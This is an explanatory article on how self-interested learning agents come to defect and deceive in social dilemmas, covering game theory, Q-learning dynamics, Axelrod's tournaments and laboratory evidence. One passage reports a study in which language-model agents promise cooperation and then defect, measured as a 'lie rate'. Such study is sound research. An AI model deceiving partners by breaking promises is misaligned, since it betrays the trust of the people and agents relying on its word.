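# How defection and deception emerge among self-interested learning agents in social dilemmas

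## What are social dilemmas, and how do agents learn from reward?

A social dilemma is a situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off if everyone does. In overfishing, for example, each boat earns more by taking a larger catch, whatever the other boats do, but the fish stock collapses when they all do this. Economists, psychologists and biologists have long used social dilemmas to study why people and animals cooperate as much as they do. Computer scientists now study these dilemmas with artificial agents, which are programs that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward.

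In multi-agent reinforcement learning, researchers put several learning agents in one environment and record what they learn to do. Many of these agents are self-interested in the narrow sense that each learns only from its own reward. Such agents often learn to defect, which means acting for their own benefit at the group's expense. When they can send one another messages, they sometimes learn to mislead. Neither outcome is inevitable, and much of the research examines what makes agents more or less likely to learn these behaviors.

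### The prisoner's dilemma and its relatives

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard small model of a social dilemma. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice, and their points depend on both choices. In each cell below, the first number is the points for the player who chooses the row.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
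| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs have conventional letters. T is the temptation payoff for exploiting a cooperator (4), R is the reward for mutual cooperation (3), P is the punishment for mutual defection (1), and S is the "sucker's" payoff for cooperating with a defector (0).

If the other player cooperates, cooperation earns 3 points and defection earns 4. If the other player defects, cooperation earns 0 and defection earns 1. Defection earns one point more in either case, so a player who doesn't know what the other will do should still defect. If the other cooperates with probability q, cooperating earns 3q on average and defecting earns 3q + 1. But each switch from cooperation to defection raises the switching player's payoff by 1 point and lowers the other player's by 3, so when both switch, both fall from 3 points to 1.

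Mutual defection is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. It is the only one in this game (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*), even though both players would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), fixing one player's move leaves the other with something like a choice between two slot machines with fixed payouts. With the payoffs above, if the fixed player cooperates, the other player earns 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. If the fixed player defects, the other earns 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting earns more in both cases, and a learner can discover this by trying both moves, without knowing that it has a partner. This applies to a single round. When the same players meet repeatedly, a defector may receive lower payoffs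 later, and the analysis changes.

The prisoner's dilemma is one member of a family. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, count a two-player game of this kind as a social dilemma when its payoffs meet four conditions:

- R > P: both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.
- R > S: a player prefers mutual cooperation to cooperating alone.
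- 2R > T + S: steady cooperation pays more than taking turns at exploiting each other. Turn-taking would average 2 points a round here, against 3.
- T > R, or P > S, or both: there is some reason to defect.

T > R is called greed because exploiting a cooperator then yields a higher payoff than cooperating with one. P > S is called fear because a player who expects defection then does better to defect too. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, a study of cooperation among organisations, reserves both terms for the payoff differences T − R and P − S, and they likewise refer to payoffs rather than emotions when applied to artificial agents.

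In the prisoner's dilemma, greed and fear both push players towards defection. Two other classic games each have only one of these motives. In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and cooperating means swerving. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. The numbers below come from Leibo and colleagues.

| Game | T | R | P | S | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) | Best reply to a cooperator | Best reply to a defector |
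|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Defect | Defect |
| Chicken | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | Defect | Cooperate |
| Stag Hunt | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | Cooperate | Defect |

The last two columns matter most for learning. In the Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium, so a pair of agents that reaches it has no reason to leave; the difficulty is reaching it. In Chicken, someone has to give way, and each player wants the other to do it. The prisoner's dilemma is the only one of these games in which a player's best single-round reply is the same whatever the partner does.

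### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for improving a program's behaviour through trial and error. At each step the agent observes a state, meaning the situation it is in, and chooses an action. The environment then returns a reward, which is a number, and a new state. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the state can be just what both players did in the previous round. That gives four possible states, so a policy consists of four choices, one for each state. The reward is T, R, P or S, depending on what both players did in that round.

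The agent's aim is a high total over time, with later rewards usually counting for less. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less. A run of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on is worth

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. With γ = 0.9, receiving three points in every round forever is worth 30, and receiving one point in every round is worth 10. Murphy also interprets 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends after the current step. Under either interpretation, a low γ makes an agent short-sighted, so it has little reason to care how its partner will respond in later rounds.

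An agent has to explore, because if it always took the action it currently rates highest, it might never discover that another was better. The most common method is to take the top-rated action most of the time and a random one with a small probability ε. With two actions and ε = 0.1, the agent takes the lower-rated action 5 percent of the time. If two such agents both rate cooperation highest, they will both cooperate in only about 90 percent of rounds. In the remaining rounds, at least one of them defects by accident.

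Q-learning, the method behind many of the experiments in this field, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run reward from taking action a in state s and acting well from then on. After each step it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward the agent just received, s′ is the new state, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate for any action available in that state. The term in brackets is the gap between the agent's old estimate and the one its latest experience supports. The learning rate α is the fraction of that gap closed by each update.

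Suppose an agent with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9 currently estimates the value of defecting in some state at 12. It defects, its partner cooperates, and it receives a reward of 4. If its best estimate in the new state is 10, the updated return is 4 + 0.9 × 10 = 13. This is 1 above the current estimate, so the estimate rises by a tenth of that, to 12.1. If the partner had defected, the reward would have been 1. With the same estimate of 10 for the new state, the return would have been 10, which is 2 below the current estimate, so the estimate would have fallen to 11.8. The agent's estimate for the same action in the same state can therefore rise or fall depending on what its partner does.

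When there are too many states to list in a table, as in a video game, a neural network computes the estimates. Leibo and colleagues trained their agents this way.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly instead of choosing actions by their estimated value. For example, an agent that cooperates with probability 0.7 plays for a while, compares the rewards that followed cooperation with those that followed defection, and shifts the probability slightly towards whichever did better. Over many such updates, spread across all the weights of a neural network, the agent's expected reward gradually rises. Learning can be slow because the reward that follows any one action is a noisy measure of that action's value. One advantage is that the agent can settle on a mixture, such as cooperating seven times in ten, which a Q-learner that always takes its top-rated action can't do, apart from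 its random exploration.

### Several learners at once

The simplest way to train several agents is independent learning. Each agent runs a single-agent method such as Q-learning and treats the other agents as part of the environment, without modeling the fact that they are also learning.

According to Garrido-Merchán, this is sound if every other agent follows a fixed policy. The remaining agent then faces a single-agent problem, and the solution to that problem is its best response to the others. In such problems, Q-learning's estimates are guaranteed to converge to the correct values if the numbers of states and actions are finite and the learning rate meets certain conditions, as Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) recount in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*. This guarantee no longer holds once the other agents are learning too, because the quantity each agent is trying to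 estimate changes while it is estimating it.

This is called non-stationarity. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) describes it as a change over time in the best choice, even though the state the agent observes is the same. In the Stag Hunt, a small change in the partner's behavior can cause this. If the partner cooperates 60 percent of the time, cooperating earns 2.4 points on average and defecting earns 2.2. If the partner's own learning lowers that rate to 40 percent, cooperating earns 1.6 and defecting earns 1.8, so defecting becomes the better choice under the same rules.

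In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is always the best action, though its payoff depends on what the partner does. Over many rounds with a partner that can respond to past moves, the best strategy depends on what the partner has learned.

Agents commonly store past experience and learn from it repeatedly, but a partner's behavior changes as it learns, so old records become outdated. Leibo and colleagues had their agents discard old data continually. Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, emptied each agent's memory after every episode. They also describe a problem that newer data does not solve. When an agent defects, the other agents learn from it, and the effects of that learning may show up much later or never appear in the defector's own records.

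When agents learn independently, each one's environment shifts because the others are adapting. An engineer who wants agents to coordinate will see this as a defect in independent learning, but Leibo and colleagues treat it as part of the phenomenon because they want to know what happens when each agent follows a particular learning rule. Most of the experiments on defection make sense only as descriptions of what such learners do, not of what an ideally rational player would do.

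### Defection, deception and emergence

Defection and deception often occur together and are easy to run together. Defection is a choice or course of behaviour that serves the individual at the group's expense. Deception is a signal or action that leads another agent to a false belief, or to act as if it held one, to the sender's benefit. Defection is a matter of whose interests an action serves, and deception of what it leads somebody else to think or do. (Stricter definitions of deception exist, and they matter once the deceiver is a machine whose beliefs are themselves in question.)

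An agent can defect without deceiving. For example, two agents that cannot communicate might defect on each other in every round, or a player might announce "I will defect" and then do so.

A bluff in Kuhn poker is an example of deception without defection. Kuhn poker is a toy game for two players with three cards, a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts one chip in the pot and receives one card. A player with the jack is certain to lose if both cards are shown. But if that player bets and an opponent with the queen folds, the player with the jack wins the pot. The bluff works because the opponent acts as if the jack were a king. It isn't defection, because one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, so the players have no common interest to betray.

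A broken promise combines defection and deception. In *Lying, Integrity, and Cooperation*, Minkler and Miceli (2002) analyse a two-stage prisoner's dilemma in which players can promise to cooperate before they choose what to do. A player who promises, is believed, and then defects gets 4 points, where open hostility would probably have brought 1. In their model, if the population has enough integrity, everyone promises to cooperate, including the agents who always lie, so you can't tell from the promise alone who will keep it.

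Researchers have applied the same idea to language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026), agents built on such models play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with and without messages. The study's "lie rate" is the percentage of defection rounds in which the defector's message promised cooperation. Without messages, agents can still defect, but the lie rate can't be measured. Because the measure compares only what an agent wrote with what it did, a broken promise that the partner ignored counts as much as one the partner relied on.

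Terms vary across the literature, and one usage is easy to misread. Anastassacos and colleagues use the same payoffs as the table above and name its four cells "mutual cooperation", "exploitation", "deception" and "mutual defection". Their "deception" is the cell in which an agent cooperates and its partner defects, which is the same event as "exploitation" seen from the losing side. A rising "deception" curve in that paper means that more agents are earning 0, and it does not show whether any agent held a false belief.

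Researchers also say that defection or deception "emerges" when nobody programmed the behaviour or rewarded it directly. Lying emerges, for example, when an agent that earns points only for winning finds that lying helps it win, but not when the agent gets a bonus for every lie or follows an instruction to lie.

Defection emerges in a stronger sense in some experiments than in others. In the prisoner's dilemma, the designer supplies an action called "defect" and a payoff table that rewards it, so only a tendency to choose that action can emerge. Leibo and colleagues built a game called Gathering, in which agents earn 1 point for each apple they collect. Agents can also fire a beam that temporarily removes a rival, but hitting a rival earns no points. None of the eight actions is labelled as defection, so an agent that learns to shoot its rivals has had to discover for itself that this leaves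 it more apples.

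## What does game theory predict when the prisoner's dilemma is repeated?

When the same two players meet repeatedly, a player who defects gains one point in that round but may lose more in later rounds. This depends first on whether the players know when the game will end.

### A known last round

Suppose both players know that they will play exactly ten rounds. Nothing follows round ten, so both defect, as they would in a single-round game. In round nine, each player knows that the other will defect in round ten regardless. Cooperating in round nine therefore can't earn any later reward, so both defect there too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to each earlier round back to the first. Two players who follow it earn 10 points each over the ten rounds, while steady cooperation would have earned them 30 each.

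A game of a thousand rounds unravels in the same way. But the argument requires each player to be sure that the other will defect at the end, that the other expects the same, and so on through every round. A player who thinks the partner might return cooperation has a reason to cooperate early and defect late, as human players often do. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016), a survey of laboratory experiments, describes a collapse of cooperation near the end as a hallmark of games with a fixed length.

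### Open-ended games

Now suppose the game has no fixed end and continues after each round with probability γ, which works like a discount factor. Backward induction then has no known last round to start from.

One strategy that can sustain cooperation here is grim trigger: cooperate until either player defects, then defect forever. Against a partner who plays it, steady cooperation is worth

R/(1 − γ) = 3/(1 − γ)

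Defecting earns T once and P in every later round:

T + γP/(1 − γ) = 4 + γ/(1 − γ)

Cooperating is at least as good when

γ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 1/3

The defector gains 1 point now and loses 2 points in every later round. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, cooperation is worth 30 points and defection 13. With γ = 0.2, cooperation is worth 3.75 and defection 4.25, so the threat of punishment is too weak to sustain cooperation.

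The threat also has to be credible. After a defection, grim trigger requires both players to defect forever, and neither can do better by cooperating alone, so both have reason to carry it out. Subgame perfect equilibrium is stricter than Nash equilibrium because it requires strategies to be best replies to one another after every possible history, including histories the players never expect to reach. Two grim-trigger players meet this requirement when γ is at least 1/3, while two players who always defect meet it at any γ.

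Win-stay, lose-shift has a much milder punishment. A player using it cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and otherwise defects. Suppose one of two such players defects once and then goes back to the rule. It earns 4 instead of 3. The players' moves now differ, so both defect in the next round and earn 1 each instead of 3. Their moves then match, so both return to cooperation. The deviation gains T − R = 1 now and costs R − P = 2 one round later, so it doesn't pay when

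γ ≥ (T − R)/(R − P) = 1/2

Because the punishment lasts only one round, the players have to care more about the future for it to work.

These thresholds depend heavily on the payoffs. Much of the literature uses T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the values from the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments. With those numbers, a player who defects once against win-stay, lose-shift gains 2 points and loses 2 points a round later. The threshold is therefore 1, so the strategy is not stable for any γ below 1. A player who defects in every round against it earns 5 and 1 alternately. That averages 3, the same as mutual cooperation, but is worth more when future payoffs are discounted because the 5 comes first.

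| Strategy, played by both | Punishment for one defection | γ needed with 4, 3, 1, 0 | γ needed with 5, 3, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | None needed | Any | Any |
| Grim trigger | Permanent defection | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | One round of mutual defection | 1/2 | None below 1 |

*Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (Usui and Ueda, 2021) tested all sixteen deterministic strategies that depend only on the previous round. For each strategy, it calculated the long-run value of both actions in all four states, assuming that the partner used the same strategy, and checked whether the strategy always picked the better action. Only the three strategies in the table passed this test for a range of γ values. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move, passed only in a special case. With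 the payoffs used here, that case is γ = 1/3, where the player is indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

### The folk theorem

Two players who always defect earn 1 point a round each, and two who play grim trigger earn 3, yet both pairs of strategies are equilibria at γ = 0.9. There are many other equilibria. According to the folk theorem, if players are patient enough, a subgame perfect equilibrium can sustain any pair of average payoffs that some pattern of play can produce, provided that each player gets more than it could guarantee for itself. In this game, a player can guarantee itself 1 point a round by always defecting.

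Mutual cooperation, at 3 points each, therefore qualifies. So does taking turns exploiting each other, which earns each player an average of 2. Even a lopsided arrangement qualifies, such as one player always cooperating while the other cooperates only every second round. The first player averages 1.5 and the second 3.5, but the first still does better than under the permanent defection that would follow if it refused.

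The theorem identifies outcomes that can last once players reach them, but it doesn't explain how players get there or which outcome they will choose. Dal Bó and Fréchette quote the economist Jean Tirole, who called the number of equilibria "an embarrassment of riches". Learning agents' starting values and learning rules help determine which equilibrium they reach, if any.

### Axelrod's tournaments

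In 1979 Axelrod invited researchers who had written about the prisoner's dilemma to submit programs for playing it, and he received fourteen. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random, and the program with the most points overall won (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015, *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*). If both players cooperated in every round of a match, each would earn 600 points. If both always defected, each would earn 200.

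Tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won the tournament with an average of 504 points, ahead of the runner-up's 500. The entrants knew the length of the matches, so backward induction predicts that every program would defect from the first move. Instead, the top eight programs cooperated with one another almost throughout, although the scores show that two of them exploited the known ending. These two, which Rapoport and colleagues abbreviate as T&C and S&R, each earned 600 points against tit-for-tat, which earned 595. Those totals match 198 rounds of mutual cooperation, one successful exploitation and one mutual defection.

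For the second tournament, Axelrod told entrants about the first results and no longer let them know when a match would end. *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reports 62 entrants, plus a random program, for a total of 63. Each pair played five matches, which averaged 151 rounds. Tit-for-tat won again. Axelrod attributed its success to the fact that it never defected first, answered a defection at once, resumed cooperation as soon as its partner did, and behaved in a way other programs could easily recognise.

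Rapoport and colleagues argue that tit-for-tat's win depended on Axelrod's choice of format, scoring and payoffs. Using the scores from the first tournament, they split the fifteen programs into three groups of five and had the group winners meet in a final. Over all 756,756 ways of forming the groups, tit-for-tat won 11 percent of the time, T&C won 30 percent and S&R won almost 25 percent. T&C and S&R both defected at the end of a match, which helped them in finals against mostly cooperative programs. In the original format, tit-for-tat had gained much of its lead from matches against less cooperative programs lower in the table.

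Their objection to the scoring is weaker, at least for self-interested learners. Tit-for-tat can never outscore its partner within a match, so it comes last in a ranking by matches won. But an agent that learns only from its own reward gains nothing from beating its partner, and it does better when both score 3 points than when it wins by 1 point to 0.5.

Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, restored the surviving programs and repeated the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63 percent of the reruns. A more elaborate program by Otto Borufsen won 31 percent, so Axelrod might have announced another winner with different random draws. The programs cooperated in 75 percent of rounds on average. Knight and colleagues attribute this to entrants who had read the first tournament's results and designed programs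 to cooperate with tit-for-tat.

Tit-for-tat loses its advantage in a more varied field. When Knight and colleagues ran 272 strategies together, the best of the 1980 entries, Borufsen's program, came sixteenth. Automated training produced most of the strategies ranked above it. Tit-for-tat never won in 50,000 repetitions of the earlier 176-strategy tournament in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. It is a good strategy in a population that already reciprocates, which is a more modest conclusion than people usually draw from Axelrod's work.

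### Mistakes

Axelrod's programs always made the move they chose, but real players make mistakes, and learning agents make some random moves on purpose to explore. The table shows the moves of two players, A and B, who cooperate until A defects by accident in round 2. The first letter is A's move, with C for cooperation and D for defection.

| Strategy, played by both | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
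|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | C, C | D, C | C, D | D, C | C, D |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | C, C | D, C | D, D | C, C | C, C |
| Grim trigger | C, C | D, C | D, D | D, D | D, D |

If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, they then take turns punishing each other, and each averages 2 points a round instead of 3. Only another mistake can end this alternation, and it is as likely to lead to mutual defection as to mutual cooperation. Over a long enough game, the pair spends a quarter of its time in each of the four outcomes, however rare the mistakes are, so they score the same on average as two players who choose their moves by tossing coins.

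This also explains why tit-for-tat is not subgame perfect. After round 2, A knows that B is about to retaliate. If A sticks to tit-for-tat, it earns 0, 4, 0, 4 and so on, worth about 19 points at γ = 0.9. If A instead accepts the punishment and keeps cooperating, it earns 0 and then 3 in every round, worth 27, so tit-for-tat is no longer A's best reply.

Knight and colleagues added a 1 percent chance that any move would flip. Average cooperation among the original programs fell from 75 to 65 percent, and tit-for-tat dropped out of the top ten. Borufsen's program, which came tenth, plays much like tit-for-tat but includes rules for escaping both alternating and mutual defection. Those rules had seldom been useful in a tournament without mistakes. Knight and colleagues acknowledge that the test isn't entirely fair to the other programs, whose authors might have written them differently if they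 had expected mistakes.

Win-stay, lose-shift recovers from the slip in two rounds. As its name suggests, the rule amounts to repeating a move after a good payoff (T or R) and changing it after a bad one (P or S). Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift*, tested it in simulated evolution, where strategies with higher payoffs spread and mutation introduced new ones. It did unexpectedly well, which they attributed to its ability to correct mistakes and to exploit unconditional cooperators. A win-stay, lose-shift player that defects by accident against somebody who always cooperates earns 4 and goes on defecting.

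Win-stay, lose-shift players exploit unconditional cooperators, which helps to protect cooperation in the population. Among tit-for-tat players, unconditional cooperators do as well as everybody else, so their numbers can grow by chance. Defectors can then invade by exploiting them. Win-stay, lose-shift players keep the number of unconditional cooperators down, so defectors have fewer players to exploit.

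However, the strategy is vulnerable to persistent defectors. Against a partner who always defects, it cooperates every second round and averages half a point per round, while the defector averages 2.5. Tit-for-tat loses only the first round, because it defects in every round after that.

### Zero-determinant strategies

In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson found a family of memory-one strategies that let one player fix a linear relation between both players' long-run average payoffs. They called these zero-determinant strategies, after a step in their proof. The other player can't break the relation, even by using a longer memory. For decades, most researchers had assumed that no simple strategy could give a player such control over a cleverer opponent.

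The proof is short in outline. Let p<sub>CC</sub> be the probability that a player cooperates after mutual cooperation, and let f<sub>CC</sub> be the share of rounds that end in mutual cooperation. Define the other three pairs similarly, with the player's own move first. Over a long game, the player must switch from cooperation to defection about as often as it switches back, so

f<sub>CC</sub>(p<sub>CC</sub> − 1) + f<sub>CD</sub>(p<sub>CD</sub> − 1) + f<sub>DC</sub>p<sub>DC</sub> + f<sub>DD</sub>p<sub>DD</sub> = 0

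This holds whatever the partner does. The partner influences the frequencies, but the player alone chooses the numbers that multiply them. Suppose the player wants its own gain above 1 point, the payoff from mutual defection, to be three times its partner's. It can choose each multiplier to be one tenth of

(own payoff − 1) − 3 × (partner's payoff − 1)

| Last round (own move first) | Own payoff − 1 | Partner's payoff − 1 | Expression | Multiplier | Probability of cooperating next |
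|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | 2 | 2 | −4 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| C, D | −1 | 3 | −10 | −1 | 0 |
| D, C | 3 | −1 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| D, D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The balance equation then requires the player's average payoff to exceed 1 by three times as much as the partner's does. The resulting rule resembles a stingy version of tit-for-tat in which the player always answers defection with defection but returns cooperation only 60 percent of the time.

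Against this rule, a partner who always defects earns 1 point a round, and so does the extortioner. A partner who cooperates at random half the time earns 1.4 while the extortioner earns 2.2, and a partner who always cooperates earns 1.8 while the extortioner earns 3.4. The partner's best response is therefore to cooperate fully, even though the extortioner gets most of the benefit. A partner that learns which action earns the most will tend to reward the player exploiting it. Refusing to cooperate would lower both players' payoffs, but the extortioner's would fall further.

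Extortion works much less well when extortioners meet each other. Two players using the rule above eventually both defect in the same round, and after that neither cooperates again, so each earns 1 point per round. An extortioner also averages 1 point against tit-for-tat, because tit-for-tat forces the two players' averages to be equal, and the only equal payoffs that fit the three-to-one relation are 1 and 1. Two tit-for-tat players who make no mistakes earn 3 points each per round.

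In an evolving population, successful extortioners become more common and so meet one another more often. The Scientist's *A Twist in Evolutionary Game Theory* (2013) reported on a study in *Nature Communications* that found the selfish strategy failed over time in such a population. This finding doesn't contradict Press and Dyson's mathematics, because an extortioner can still profit from a partner that adapts, as long as it doesn't meet many other extortioners.

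Other zero-determinant strategies are generous. They set the relation between the players' payoffs so that the player using them bears the larger share of any shortfall below the mutual-cooperation payoff. When Knight and colleagues added strategies from a later tournament to Axelrod's second field, a generous zero-determinant strategy came first, but zero-determinant strategies as a whole were spread across the ranking.

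### What people do

Laboratory experiments offer some evidence on the question the folk theorem leaves open. In a typical experiment, pairs of people play for money, and after each round the game continues with a fixed probability. When the game ends, players start again with new partners. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers, with 2,415 participants and more than 157,000 choices.

They used a statistical model to estimate how often people cooperate in the first round under different conditions. One set of their estimates exactly matches the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0 once they are put on a common scale. The entries below are percentages.

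| | γ = 0.105 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First repeated game | 49 | 55 | 62 |
| Seventh repeated game | 30 | 49 | 69 |
| Fifteenth repeated game | 20 | 50 | 81 |

At first, the chance of future rounds has only a small effect on cooperation. With experience, people cooperate less when the game is likely to be short and more when it is likely to be long, and by the fifteenth game the gap is 61 percentage points. Experiments from the 1970s and 1980s found weak effects, probably because each participant played only one repeated game under each set of conditions.

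The expected length of the game only partly explains cooperation. Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* compared open-ended games with games of a fixed length. According to the survey, participants cooperated significantly more in the open-ended games even when the expected length was the same. Evidence from other social dilemmas is more mixed. A later study of contributions to a public good found that contributions were no higher in open-ended games, although they fell more sharply towards the end of fixed-length games.

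The grim-trigger threshold partly predicts when people cooperate. By the fifteenth game, 53 percent of participants cooperated in the opening round when an equilibrium could sustain mutual cooperation, compared with 17 percent when none could. But nearly half still defected when cooperation could be sustained, and some treatments well above the threshold produced very little cooperation. In one of them, the loss from being exploited (P − S) was eight times the benefit of mutual cooperation over mutual defection (R − P). People clearly respond to the sucker's payoff S, even though it doesn't appear in the grim-trigger threshold.

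They have good reason to, because they don't know what their partner will do. Suppose a player thinks that the partner will use grim trigger with probability p and will otherwise always defect. With the payoffs used here, playing grim trigger is the better choice when

p ≥ (1 − γ)/(2γ)

At γ = 0.4, which is above the threshold of 1/3, cooperating is worthwhile only if the player is at least 75 percent confident that the partner will cooperate. The figure is 50 percent at γ = 0.5 and under 6 percent at γ = 0.9. Economists call cooperation risk dominant when a player who thinks the partner is equally likely to cooperate or defect should cooperate. In the pooled data, 63 percent of participants cooperated by the fifteenth game where cooperation was risk dominant, and 20 percent where it wasn't. Risk dominance did not guarantee that most people would cooperate, and rates were high only where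 cooperation was worthwhile even for players with little confidence in their partner.

People also respond to their recent experience. Participants were 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate with a new partner if their previous partner had opened with cooperation. They were also about six points more likely to cooperate if their previous game had lasted 15 rounds instead of five. Chance early encounters could therefore lead two groups with the same payoffs to cooperate at different rates, especially if their initial confidence that others would cooperate was close to the level at which cooperation becomes worthwhile.

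Always defecting, grim trigger and tit-for-tat account for most of what people do. Win-stay, lose-shift is never common, despite its success in simulated evolution. Its ability to repair mistakes may have been of little use in these experiments, because participants saw exactly what their partners had chosen and every choice was carried out correctly.

Simple learning programs seem to respond to some of the same conditions as people. *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Schaefer, 2023) compared human cooperation rates with those of pairs of Q-learners under similar payoffs and discount factors. The correlations were consistently above 0.8.

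## Why do simple learning agents drift into defection?

The repeated prisoner's dilemma has cooperative equilibria, but a learning agent has to find one by trial and error, usually starting from nearly random moves and facing a partner that is doing the same.

### Learners without memory

Suppose that two players remember nothing of earlier rounds. One cooperates with probability p and the other with probability q. The first player's expected payoff per round is

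V = pqR + p(1 − q)S + (1 − p)qT + (1 − p)(1 − q)P

A policy-gradient learner moves p in whichever direction raises V. To find that direction, differentiate V with respect to p while holding q fixed:

∂V/∂p = q(R − T) + (1 − q)(S − P)

In any prisoner's dilemma, R − T and S − P are both negative, so the slope is negative for every value of q. With the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, it is always −1. Each learner therefore keeps lowering its probability of cooperating until it reaches zero, whatever the other does.

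With these payoffs the formula for V simplifies to 1 − p + 3q. If both probabilities start at 0.5, each player earns 2 points a round. Suppose each player follows its own gradient and lowers its probability of cooperating by 0.01 at every update. It gains 0.01 points from its own change and loses 0.03 from its partner's, so each update leaves both players 0.02 points a round worse off. After 50 updates neither cooperates and each earns 1 point a round.

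Making the players more patient doesn't help, because a partner without memory can't respond to the last round, so cooperating now never brings more cooperation later. Different payoffs can change the outcome. In the Stag Hunt, the same slope is 2q − 1, so two learners that both start above one half will learn to hunt the stag together.

Q-learners without memory keep one estimate for each action and update it only when they take that action. Dolgopolov (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in a Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a version in which each estimate moves towards the payoff just received, without counting future rewards. Suppose two such learners have settled into mutual defection, with an estimate of 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating. If one of them cooperates alone, it gets 0, which confirms its low estimate. Its partner gets 4, which raises the partner's estimate for defecting.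 Either player's estimate for cooperating can rise only if both happen to cooperate in the same round.

With ε = 0.1, each player cooperates by accident 5 percent of the time, so both cooperate in only one round out of 400, while exactly one does in 38 out of 400. With a learning rate of α = 0.1, both players must cooperate by accident four times to raise a player's estimate for cooperation from 0 to above 1, and each time the player cooperates alone in between, the estimate falls again.

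Mutual cooperation is easier to break up than mutual defection because experiments by one player at a time are enough. A player who experiments with defection earns 4, while its cooperating partner earns 0. As the exploration rate ε shrinks, simultaneous experiments by both players become rare much faster than experiments by one player. Dolgopolov proved that in the limit of very rare exploration, mutual defection is the only outcome that lasts.

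This result depends on the exploration rule. Under Boltzmann exploration, an agent tries an action less often the further the action's estimated value falls below the highest estimate. These learners can end up cooperating if α is high enough and the payoffs are favourable. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, Dolgopolov's condition still gives defection when α is below 1/3. Above 1/3, the two outcomes are exactly balanced, and a slightly lower payoff for mutual defection would shift a fast learner towards cooperation.

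His condition depends on R, P and S, whereas the grim-trigger threshold depends on T, R and P. A change in the payoffs can therefore make cooperation easier to sustain in equilibrium without making these learners any more likely to reach it.

More exploration helps a pair leave mutual defection but does little to keep it out. Compte (2023), in *Q-learning with biased policy rules*, simulated memoryless Q-learners that count future rewards. He used the payoffs T = 2.5, R = 2, P = 1 and S = −0.5 and started each pair with defection rated slightly higher than cooperation. The table shows the percentage of pairs that left mutual defection at some point in 10,000 rounds.

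| Learning rate | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| α = 0.3 | 6 | 20 | 86 |
| α = 0.5 | 27 | 92 | 100 |

At α = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, nearly every pair escaped, yet the average payoff implies that both agents cooperated in only about 16 percent of rounds. At ε = 0.2, every pair escaped and the figure was 7 percent. An agent that explores often and revises its estimates quickly soon learns both that cooperation has become worthwhile and that exploiting a cooperator is worth more.

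### Learners with memory

A player that remembers the last round can reward cooperation and punish defection. But reciprocating pays only if the partner reciprocates too. Suppose the partner plays tit-for-tat with probability ρ and otherwise always defects. With γ = 0.6, the whole game is worth:

| | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Play tit-for-tat** | 7.5 | 1.5 |
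| **Always defect** | 5.5 | 2.5 |

Tit-for-tat is the better choice when ρ exceeds 1/3, the same threshold as for grim trigger, (1 − γ)/(2γ). Economists, including Kasberger, Martin and colleagues in *Algorithmic Cooperation* (2026), call the range below this threshold the "basin of attraction of always defect". In this range, a learner that tries both strategies earns more from defecting and shifts towards it. Its partner then meets less reciprocity and has more reason to defect as well. Above the threshold, the same process favours reciprocity.

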